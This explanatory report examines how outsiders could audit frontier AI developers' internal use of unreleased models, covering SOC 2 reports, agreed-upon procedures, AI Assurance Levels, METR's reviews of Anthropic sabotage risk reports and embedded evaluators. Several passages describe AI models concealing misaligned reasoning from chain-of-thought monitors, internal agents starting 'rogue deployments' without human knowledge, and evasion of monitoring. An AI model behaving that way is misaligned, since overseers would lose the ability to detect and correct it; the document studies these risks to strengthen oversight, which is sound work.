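The auditor can improve her chances of finding a problem by deliberately choosing riskier access grants, such as those given to administrators or to agents with broad permissions, or those approved at three in the morning. This usually finds more problems than a random sample, but she can no longer use the formula for random samples because the grants she picked do not represent the rest. A good examination would use both methods and report their results separately.

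For a rule like this one, a short program can compare the approval and access times of all 400 grants in seconds. This removes sampling error, so if three grants in the log broke the rule, the program will find all three.

But the program can only check what is in the log. If administrators had opened access for 20 more people without using the approval system, the true deviation rate would be 20 out of 420, or nearly 5%, but the program would report zero. A sample from the same log would miss them too. The auditor therefore has to test the log itself by watching staff extract it, looking for gaps in its numbering, and comparing it with a separate record of which accounts used the model. The problem is worse when a whole model is missing from the inventory.

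### Deviations and the four opinions

When an auditor finds a deviation during testing, she asks why it happened, whether it is likely to have happened elsewhere, and whether another control limited the damage. In the earlier example, an engineer had access for 80 minutes before the second approval. If a fault in the access system allowed this, every other grant is suspect, and the auditor should test more of them. If an administrator overrode the system once, she would want to know who else can do so. A Type 2 report lists the deviation in either case, usually with management's explanation.

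She then decides which of four opinions to give.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | An example with the access rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Unqualified** | She has enough evidence, and the description, design and operation meet the criteria in all material respects | Two approvals came a few minutes late, and logs confirm that nobody used the access in between |
| **Qualified** | There is a material problem, or a material gap in the evidence, but it affects only part of the subject | Approval worked, but for two months access for one type of agent never expired |
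| **Adverse** | The problems are material and pervasive | Several teams routinely opened access without approval, though management's description presented the rule as universal |
| **Disclaimer** | She could not get enough evidence, and what she might have missed could be both material and pervasive | The developer had deleted most of the access logs |

A "qualified" opinion is unfavorable, despite the everyday meaning of the word. A disclaimer is not a finding of failure, but a company that receives one because it can't produce its logs still has a serious problem. An unqualified opinion can come with a list of deviations that the auditor considered too small to matter, so a careful reader reads the test results first.

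The auditor's conclusion depends heavily on which deviations count as "material", which roughly means important enough to influence the people relying on the report. Three late approvals in 400 would rarely be material for a supplier of payroll software, but even one might be for the developer of a model that can break into other companies' systems. Neither the developer nor the auditor should decide what is material after seeing the results, so it would be better for the criteria to specify beforehand that certain deviations, such as any unapproved access to the weights, always are.

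A company may share its SOC 2 report with customers, regulators, suppliers and directors (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017), but wider use is restricted, partly because readers need some knowledge of the system to understand the tests. A related report for the public, called SOC 3, contains management's assertion, a short description of the system and the accountant's report (Journal of Accountancy). It leaves out the tests and their results.

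A developer could use the same arrangement for internal models, giving a full report to its board and regulators and a short one to everyone else. This would keep the details of monitoring private, but the public would learn only the auditor's opinion, not that three approvals were late or how many approvals the auditor had checked.

### What developers' existing certificates cover

According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, OpenAI and Anthropic already disclose SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates through their trust centres, the web pages where companies present their security credentials to customers. When the paper was published in December 2025, there was little evidence that outside assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

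An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages information security, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how it manages AI. The first could reasonably include the protection of model weights, and the second could include decisions about internal use. Whether they do depends on the scope the company agreed with its certifier.

A certificate in a trust centre doesn't by itself show whether its scope includes research environments or unreleased models. A SOC 2 examination covers systems that provide services to customers, so a group of computers that only researchers use would normally fall outside it unless management chose to include them. The same login system might protect both the customer service and the research code, in which case an auditor who tested it for the customer service would also have tested something useful about internal access. But she wouldn't have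 tested whether anyone approved a particular unreleased model, or which permissions its agents had.

To find out whether an audit covered internal models, a reader needs the scope statement on the ISO certificate and the system description in the full SOC 2 report, which the company may share only with certain readers. Useful questions include whether the description names the research clusters, whether "production" includes models that only staff use, and whether AI agents count as users for the access controls. Unless the documents clearly state that internal models are included, it is safer to assume that nobody has examined their use. The existing certificates and reports are still useful for their intended purpose of showing customers whether a developer protects their data.

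### Three routes to a report on internal use

A developer that wants an accountant's report on internal use could add criteria to its SOC 2 examination, commission a separate examination, or ask for agreed-upon procedures.

Adding criteria to SOC 2 is the most convenient option because the developer already has an auditor, a system description and staff who know how to collect the evidence. But the new criteria would lack a status that the standard ones have. According to the AICPA, the standard criteria count as suitable by definition because they come from a body its governing council has designated, so nobody has to argue about whether they are objective or complete. The auditor would have to determine whether new criteria on internal deployment were suitable. The bigger drawback is that SOC 2 focuses on customers. A section on unreleased models would fit poorly in a report about a commercial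 service, and a reader might not notice if it were dropped the following year.

A bespoke examination avoids this by starting from the subject. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* describes the AICPA's attestation standards as building blocks, with one section of concepts for all engagements and further sections for each level of service. An accountant can use the same rules to examine something other than a SOC 2 system. She can also reuse the trust services criteria, because the AICPA allows them to be applied to organisations that don't serve customers in this way, to a single function within a company, or to one type of information. The developer could therefore take its access criteria from the standard set and write new ones for safety reviews, agents' permissions and restarts. The main work would be writing the new criteria well, and readers would have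 no earlier reports to compare with the first one.

The trust services criteria are generally unsuitable for judging whether the developer complied with a law or contract. The AICPA has a separate standard for reports on compliance.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out specified steps and reports what she found, without giving an opinion. For the access rule, she might report that both approvals came before access opened in 397 of 400 grants, and that in the other three the second approval came 12, 40 and 80 minutes after it opened. Readers can use these findings without agreeing on what "effective" means, and a regulator can decide for itself whether three late approvals are too many. But readers also have to decide whether the steps were the right ones, because an accountant who agreed only to check approvals has no duty to look for ways to get access without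 them.

| | Standard for judging | What the reader gets | Main weakness for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SOC 2 with added criteria** | Trust services criteria plus new ones | Opinion, with tests and results in a Type 2 report | Built around services to customers |
| **Bespoke examination** | Criteria chosen or written for internal use | Opinion | Untried criteria and no earlier reports to compare |
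| **Agreed-upon procedures** | None; the parties agree on steps | Findings | No conclusion, and the steps may miss the real problem |
| **ISO/IEC 42001 certification** | The standard's requirements for a management system | Certificate | Too general to show whether staff followed a particular rule |

ISO/IEC 42001 is broader than all three. AARC-360's *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026) lists risks, ethics, transparency and oversight among the matters the standard covers. The only public result is a certificate from an accredited body, whereas a Type 2 report would set out each test and deviation.

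Agreed-upon procedures look like the best place to start, because they don't require the field to settle its criteria first and would quickly show which records developers actually keep. The board or a regulator should choose the steps, since a developer that chooses its own can pick those it expects to pass. After a year or two of findings, somebody would have a better idea of what goes wrong and could write criteria for a bespoke examination. The New York accountants' society (NYSSCPA, 2025) summarises a report by the American and Canadian accounting institutes, which says accountants should take an active part in developing criteria for AI assurance. Accountants stand to gain from this work, but they know how to write a rule that two people will apply in the same way. They would need AI researchers to tell them which rules are worth testing.

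### SOC 2 with tests of AI agents

*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 19 October 2026) reports that the AICPA has joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. The partners call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai describes it as a SOC 2 examination paired with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents, with quarterly retesting. She considers it promising, though her firm audits against AIUC-1 and so has an interest in its success.

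Unlike SOC 2, AIUC-1 provides evidence about how an agent behaves. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm independently collects evidence and reports on it. The tests put the agent through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. Sensiba (2026), another accredited firm, says auditors also review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. For an agent with access to a company's systems, combining the tests with this review is much better than using either alone, because logs can show what the agent has done and hostile prompts can show what it might do if someone tried to mislead it.

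An agent that is not for sale can also qualify. In August, KPMG (2026) announced that aIQ Capture, an agent it had developed, had received the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. CFO Dive reports that KPMG uses the agent internally to interview its professionals by voice and turn their expertise into material for client work. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

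So the offering could in principle cover an AI developer's internal agents, but it would suit research agents poorly. KPMG's interviewer is a finished tool with a fixed job, while a research agent may get a new underlying model, new tools and new permissions within a month. After each change, it may no longer be the agent that AIUC tested. The aIQ Capture tests also included content safety, which a helpful-only model would presumably fail by design. For such a model, the important controls are external, such as limits on who may use it and what it can access.

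The SOC 2 half could examine those controls only if management put the research environment in scope. Even with everything in scope, quarterly testing is slow for this purpose. A model could enter internal use just after one round of tests, stay there for six weeks as Mythos Preview did, and be replaced before the next round.

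## What an auditor can learn without the model's weights

An auditor working without the model's weights should put less trust in sources the company can easily influence. A manager can write a reassuring letter in an afternoon, but falsifying the logs of three separate systems would take several people and some skill.

### Which evidence is hardest to shape

Written representations, the formal statements of fact that management gives an auditor, are the easiest evidence for a developer to shape. They are still useful because management may be the only source for a claim like "we have told you about every model we run", and a signature makes a named person answerable if the claim is false. The signer of a false statement could be lying, but probably more often she doesn't know it is false. For example, an executive who states that no team trained a model in a certain way is relying on what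 the teams told her.

A policy shows what the company meant to happen, but not whether anyone followed it. It is slightly better evidence than a representation, because staff have usually read it and might object if it were entirely false.

Interviews are harder for a company to control, because it can't fully script what twenty people will say in private. Staff can explain who really makes a decision and which approvals are a formality. But the company may choose whom the auditor meets, and those people may be afraid to speak openly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the three wrote that former colleagues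 were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an auditor interviewing OpenAI's staff soon afterwards would have had to allow for people holding back.

An advantage of decision records, such as minutes, approvals and written objections, is that people write them before knowing how things will turn out. They can show what reviewers knew when they approved a model for internal use, and whether anyone disagreed. They mislead when the real decision happened in a private chat and the minutes only ratify it. People who expect auditors to read the minutes may also write them with auditors in mind.

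System-generated logs don't depend on anyone's memory or diligence, so they are usually the best evidence of who or what used an unreleased model. But they can be incomplete or misleading, depending on how people set up logging and access. An engineer may have turned logging off for a job that produced too many entries. Or she may have given an agent her own credentials, and then the log records the agent's work under her name even if she never saw it.

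Compute allocation records show which jobs used the company's AI chips and for how long. They can reveal a model missing from the inventory, because it is hard to train or heavily use a large model without occupying many chips. Brundage and colleagues call the systematic tracking of this use "compute accounting", and want auditors to look for significant undisclosed training runs. They concede that this is technically difficult and that auditors doing less intensive work will probably have to trust the company's figures. Job labels are typed in by people, so a training run might be labeled "evaluation". Some dangerous acts, such as copying the weights, use almost no computing power and so barely show up in the records.

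Unannounced live observation is the hardest evidence to stage. An auditor might ask an administrator to display every agent currently running on an unreleased model and each agent's permissions. She would see the real state of the system, but only at that moment.

This order is a rough guide. A rehearsed demonstration is easier to fake than an old email archive, and logs that the research team can edit are weaker evidence than minutes kept by someone outside the team. Comparing sources that different people control helps most. Suppose management states that the inventory is complete, and the usage logs match it, but 5% of the chips ran jobs that belong to no listed model. The auditor can then ask what those jobs were. She could also check total chip use against a cloud supplier's bills, which the developer doesn't write.

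### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 indicate how far an auditor relied on the company's word. Each level includes the access of the level below and adds more. The table separates access to models and technical systems from evidence about the organisation, because an audit can be strong on one and weak on the other. An API lets the auditor send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. "Gray-box" access gives a partial view of a model's internal workings, and "white-box" access gives a full one.

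| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Models and technical systems** | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; compute allocation records | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed compute accounting | Inspection of weights; tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware itself |
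| **Organisational evidence** | Written representations; organisation chart; interviews with key staff | Safety documents; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Authority to examine any process or decision; relevant internal messages | Several independently selected audit teams; short-notice inspections |
| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
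| **Can miss** | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |
| **Estimated cost** | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
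| **Expected readiness** | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper calls its cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits of internal use differ greatly. An AAL-1 auditor might report that she tested a model for three weeks and found no sign that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers could infer little from this about other models that staff use. An AAL-2 auditor would draw mainly on direct evidence, and might report that she had repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its approval rule for a particular deployment.

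All four levels require access to a model, not just an examination of processes, but they do not always require its weights. An auditor could complete an AAL-1 audit without the weights, because she can send prompts through an API.

Suppose a team of accountants spends six months with a developer. They read its decision records, interview staff in every department, check compute records and test all 400 access grants, but never use a model. Their organisational evidence might match AAL-2, but the audit wouldn't qualify even for AAL-1, because nobody tested what the models could do or whether their safeguards worked.

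Without access to the model, the accountants could confirm that a reviewer had signed a set of test results, but not that the results were correct. They could confirm that the version number in the test report matched the one in the access log, but an AAL-2 auditor would also use statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to check that the tested model was the one in use. To report honestly, the accountants would therefore need to describe the organisational evidence in full, state that they had no model access, and claim no AAL.

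### What METR learned by reading and asking

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outsider can learn mainly by reading documents and asking questions. METR judged whether Anthropic had good grounds to say that certain models posed little catastrophic risk. These reviews are separate from the annual third-party review of procedures under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

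METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, acting on their own, would contribute to a later catastrophe. Over about ten weeks, Anthropic gave the reviewers its unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, and sample data from its alignment tests. It also shared the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold.

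The reviewers asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which their conclusions would depend. Several concerned the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. If trainers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down, which would falsely reassure people who read its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that any such training pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

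The reviewers' question exposed a miscommunication inside Anthropic about how it trained its own models. This is a common danger with written representations, which can be wrong without anyone lying. The error came to light because the reviewers asked and Anthropic checked, not because the reviewers found it in a training record. A developer that wanted to hide the problem could have repeated its first answer.

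METR tried to guard against false answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's responses, and sought private interviews with staff who had not yet seen those responses. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let the reviewers contact them and other employees directly. By the time of publication, the reviewers had interviewed one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies. The reviewers also had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into newer models. METR warned that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

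METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident in places. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might reason in misaligned ways without ever writing that reasoning down. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* largely agrees with the reviews but does not endorse every concern.

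The exchange on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was more detailed. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and its private answers settled some objections and weakened others. For example, it disclosed that an automated scan for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of its training environments, and that people had then checked whether those environments looked worse than the rest. It also admitted that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to do suspicious tasks unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

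The review also shows why an auditor should ask for original answers instead of a summary. Anthropic's report relied on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had initially considered this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR could not tell how much the follow-up had pressured them.

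METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic revised its report in response to the review, and METR published assessments of both versions. METR (2026) directs readers to its assessment of the original, which is sensible because the revised version alone would make Anthropic's first attempt look better than it was.

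A third review, METR (2026), was harsher. It found that the evidence in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's survey was small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on this evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field.

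In both 2026 reviews, METR drew some of its confidence from what happened after Anthropic released the model, and this evidence doesn't exist for an unreleased model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's report nor the review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't address whether Anthropic should be using that model internally.

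For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them highly robust against countermeasures.

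METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR depends on good relations with developers, which made it slower to challenge redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

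### Protecting secrets from the auditor's readers, and from the auditor

Developers can show an auditor sensitive material without letting her take it away. The simplest way is for her to read it at the company's offices, or on a monitored computer that the company issues. But the company may see which files she opens and work out what she suspects. For tests of models, Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the auditor's work. The same protection would help when she searches records.

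A developer can also limit access to a small cleared team. Companies do this in mergers, where a "clean team" sees confidential information but stays out of decisions where that information would create a conflict. In 2025 Anthropic initially shared its draft with only a few people at METR, who could later discuss it with the organisation's core staff. Small teams leak less but have fewer people to notice a mistake. The right specialist may be ineligible, since export controls can restrict what foreign nationals may see. An auditor who also works for competitors could carry ideas from one laboratory to another.

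An auditor usually signs a nondisclosure agreement and can face liability or professional sanctions if she breaks it. But the same agreement could let the company control her conclusions. For the March 2026 review, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but didn't use it. METR reworded only one minor point, to reveal less about training. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions.

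When the public gets only a redacted version of a report, someone needs to check the redactions. METR asked what Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether the removal fairly balanced secrecy against the public interest, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement. In 2025 METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be fairly sure that Anthropic hadn't removed anything else. In 2026 it found that all five redactions protected Anthropic and took little away from the public's understanding, although Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them.

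Automated summaries are a newer option for records too sensitive to show even to a cleared team. An AI system could read a year of internal messages and report how often staff discussed bypassing an approval. But the auditor would have to trust the system, which would be harder if it ran on the developer's own model. She could test it by planting messages with known content and checking whether they appeared in the summary, or by reading a random sample of the originals on site. A related technique is to run an evaluation inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that keeps the auditor's and the developer's information hidden from each other. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems outside production.

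Some requests for access will still fail. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may when they can't get evidence. Secrecy would then count against the company, so it would need a fair way to challenge requests it thought excessive.

### What the public can see

Most transparency proposals have to specify which facts should be public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* sorts the information into four categories and suggests publishing high-level accounts while giving sensitive details to trusted reviewers or regulators.

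| | Suitable for the public | For trusted reviewers or regulators |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Selected test scores; broad differences from public models; after a short delay, which model family an internal model belongs to | Detailed figures on computing power that would reveal strategy |
| **Usage** | General kinds of work, such as coding or generating training data | The specific training pipelines involved and how much the model does unsupervised |
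| **Safeguards** | General methods of alignment training; redacted accounts of monitoring | Details of monitors and classifiers that would help someone evade them |
| **Governance** | Summaries of prohibited uses, incident procedures and policy reviews | Which employees have access; details of internal and external audits |

The paper prioritises four disclosures that it describes as valuable and relatively easy to make: which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it plans to respond, how internal models differ in ability from public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. An auditor who examines processes could check the last one well by recalculating the proportion from code-review records.

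Developers would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, or every 90 days if that came sooner. A developer could understate its risks if nobody could check its reports. The paper acknowledges this but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later hold their published claims against them. This seems too optimistic for facts that would never come out without an audit, such as a model having run for a month without monitoring.

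### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to bringing independent evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access is useful. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a model used internally might already have caused harm. Testing the final version also can't show whether the company's monitors cover all deployments or how staff respond to a warning.

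An auditor who works in the developer's building can watch people make decisions. She can ask an engineer about an unfamiliar job the day it appears, before anyone has prepared an explanation, and compare what people say at lunch with what they write in the minutes. This could give her several of the stronger kinds of evidence at once, though much depends on where she can go and whom she can talk to.

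Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Anthropic then went further with METR, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access.

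Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is an improvement on March, when Anthropic could have blocked the whole review.

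Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic considers necessary for all evaluators of frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The lowest tier doesn't yet meet the last condition.

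OpenAI announced its programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four AI research organisations as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, including during internal deployment. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

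Auditors can examine OpenAI's internal work in detail, but OpenAI can limit what they see. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will provide unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it would be unflattering. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may consult, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes.

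Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That conclusion is right on the published terms, which give assessors an approved list of staff to speak to, a restriction employees don't normally face.

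Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because readers need to know what an evaluator could not see to judge how far to trust its conclusion. If Apollo reports that it found no subversion but that OpenAI refused a third of its requests, readers can still learn from the finding while giving it less weight.

These agreements also help check the predicted readiness dates for the AI Assurance Levels. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be achievable by early to mid-2026 if the field invested in ways to protect intellectual property and standardised its methods. METR's four-company pilot that spring already went beyond AAL-1 in some respects, since it covered whole companies and their internal models. But its assessment window was one month, and OpenAI still said in November that embedded work had no standards. METR's arrangement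 at Anthropic looks capable of supporting an AAL-2 audit. If it is, the predicted date was a few months too early. AAL-3 by early 2027 looks doubtful, because it requires white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything, and even METR can't see Anthropic's model architecture. The announced terms include nothing like AAL-4's hardware checks.

Most of the new access is also for research on models. OpenAI's four assessors will study alignment, monitoring and the quality of tests. Going by ITPro's description of their projects, none of them will check whether staff and agents had approval before using an unreleased model, or whether that access ended on time.

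## How internal auditors, outside auditors and the board divide the work

People inside the company will probably do much of the checking of the approvals and expiry dates, because they are there every day and can see sensitive records without taking them outside. But they also work for the company they are checking, so most proposals combine several groups of checkers under the label "layered", which has two different meanings in this field.

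### Layers by object and layers by distance

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) divides audits by what the auditor examines. A governance audit covers the company's procedures, responsibilities and incentives. A model audit covers what a model can do and where it fails, before anyone builds a product on it. An application audit checks over time whether a finished product works as intended and what effects it has. The audits depend on each other. For example, monitoring a product over time requires a monitoring plan, and an outsider learns from a governance audit whether the developer has one.

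Mökander and colleagues want outsiders to conduct all three types of audit (governance, model and application), because internal auditors may collude with colleagues and executives may ignore advice that threatens the business. They would give governance auditors broad access to premises, documents and staff, partly so that they can examine high-risk projects the company would rather not discuss publicly. Unreleased models are one example. But their scheme largely assumes that one company builds the model and others build applications with it. A developer that gives tools and permissions to its own unreleased model does both, so an auditor would need to treat each type of internal agent as an application.

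Checks can also be layered by how far the checkers are from the work. The best-known version is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association. Operating teams do the work and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff support and challenge those teams. Internal audit independently tests how well these arrangements work and reports to the board. Outside auditors and regulators are even further from the work. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI companies.

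A company can have several parts of its work audited without having several groups audit them, and vice versa. If its own staff audited its governance, models and agents, it could truthfully claim three layers of audit even though no outsider had checked anything. Five separate groups could also review the same policy without any of them looking at an access log.

### Who does what in a disputed deployment

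Suppose a research team wants agents running on an unreleased model to edit training code. A safety reviewer objects because the tests covered an earlier checkpoint. The head of research overrules her, as company policy allows, and the agents start work.

| | Part in the dispute | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| **Research team** | Requests the deployment and owns its risks; its head approves it | Request, test results and approval, to the risk staff |
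| **Risk and compliance staff** | Challenge the approval and monitor the agents | The objection and the reasons for overruling it, to internal audit and the board committee |
| **Internal audit** | Tests which checkpoint staff evaluated, whether the override followed the policy, and what the agents did | Findings, to the board committee, with a copy to management |
| **Outside auditor** | Repeats some of these tests and looks for overrides that nobody reported | A conclusion, to the committee and other report users |
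| **Board committee** | Decides whether the company may accept the risk | An order to the chief executive, and a request that internal audit confirm the result |

Only management and the board can force a remedy. An internal auditor can report that the tests covered the wrong checkpoint, but she shouldn't have the power to stop the agents, because she would later have to audit her own decision. An outside auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion. The board can overrule or replace executives, but it may hear about the problem too late. Anthropic, for example, commits in its policy to updating its board on noncompliance every quarter. Between updates, a company could replace the disputed model with a new one.

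The most important rule therefore covers what happens to the agents while people disagree. The head of research wins by default if they keep running, but if any objection stops them, one reviewer can hold up research for weeks without a good reason. A sensible compromise would be to pause only dangerous permissions, such as editing training code, and require a named director to decide within two days. An auditor could easily check whether the developer follows this rule by comparing the times of the objection, the pause and the decision.

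### The case for an internal audit function

In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a permanent function that evaluates a company's risk management and controls. It is organisationally independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first argued that frontier AI companies should have such a function, since they did not seem to have one.

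Schuett starts from the fact that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for most of their information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that assessment. Schuett mentions that OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, when directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. He concedes that it is hard to know what an internal audit function would have changed.

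Schuett also wants internal auditors to attend meetings and interview staff to see whether a company follows its safety framework or merely ticks boxes. They could take whistleblower reports too. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, although well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice.

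*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez et al., December 2025) developed this proposal by examining the choices a company would have to make about scope, sourcing, frequency and access.

Internal auditors could examine models, the systems around them, or governance. Testing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and can delay releases, and its results go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, but they can miss technical failures. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. System audits cover access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response, and can use methods from ordinary IT auditing. They look like the best place to start when auditing internal deployment, though they can't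 show how dangerous the model behind the controls is.

**Sourcing.** A company can employ its internal auditors, hire an outside firm to do the whole job, or combine the two.

| | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| **In-house** | Auditors know the systems and can follow up old problems; secrets stay inside the company | Outsiders may doubt their independence; former safety staff may audit controls they helped design |
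| **Co-sourced** | An internal head of audit keeps control of the plan and brings in specialists | Responsibilities can become blurred; the company must build secure ways to share information |
| **Outsourced** | Quick to set up; brings experience from other companies; looks more independent | Requires the most outside sharing of secrets; the firm knows less about the company and may also sell it consulting |

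Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can call on outside specialists. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider, and was doing most of it in-house by 2024.

The paper suggests that a co-sourced specialist could rely on checked answers and structured lists of assumptions instead of seeing the most sensitive evidence, and gives METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an example. But in that review, Anthropic's first answer about its training turned out to be wrong, so an internal auditor should check such answers against the original records before passing them to the specialist.

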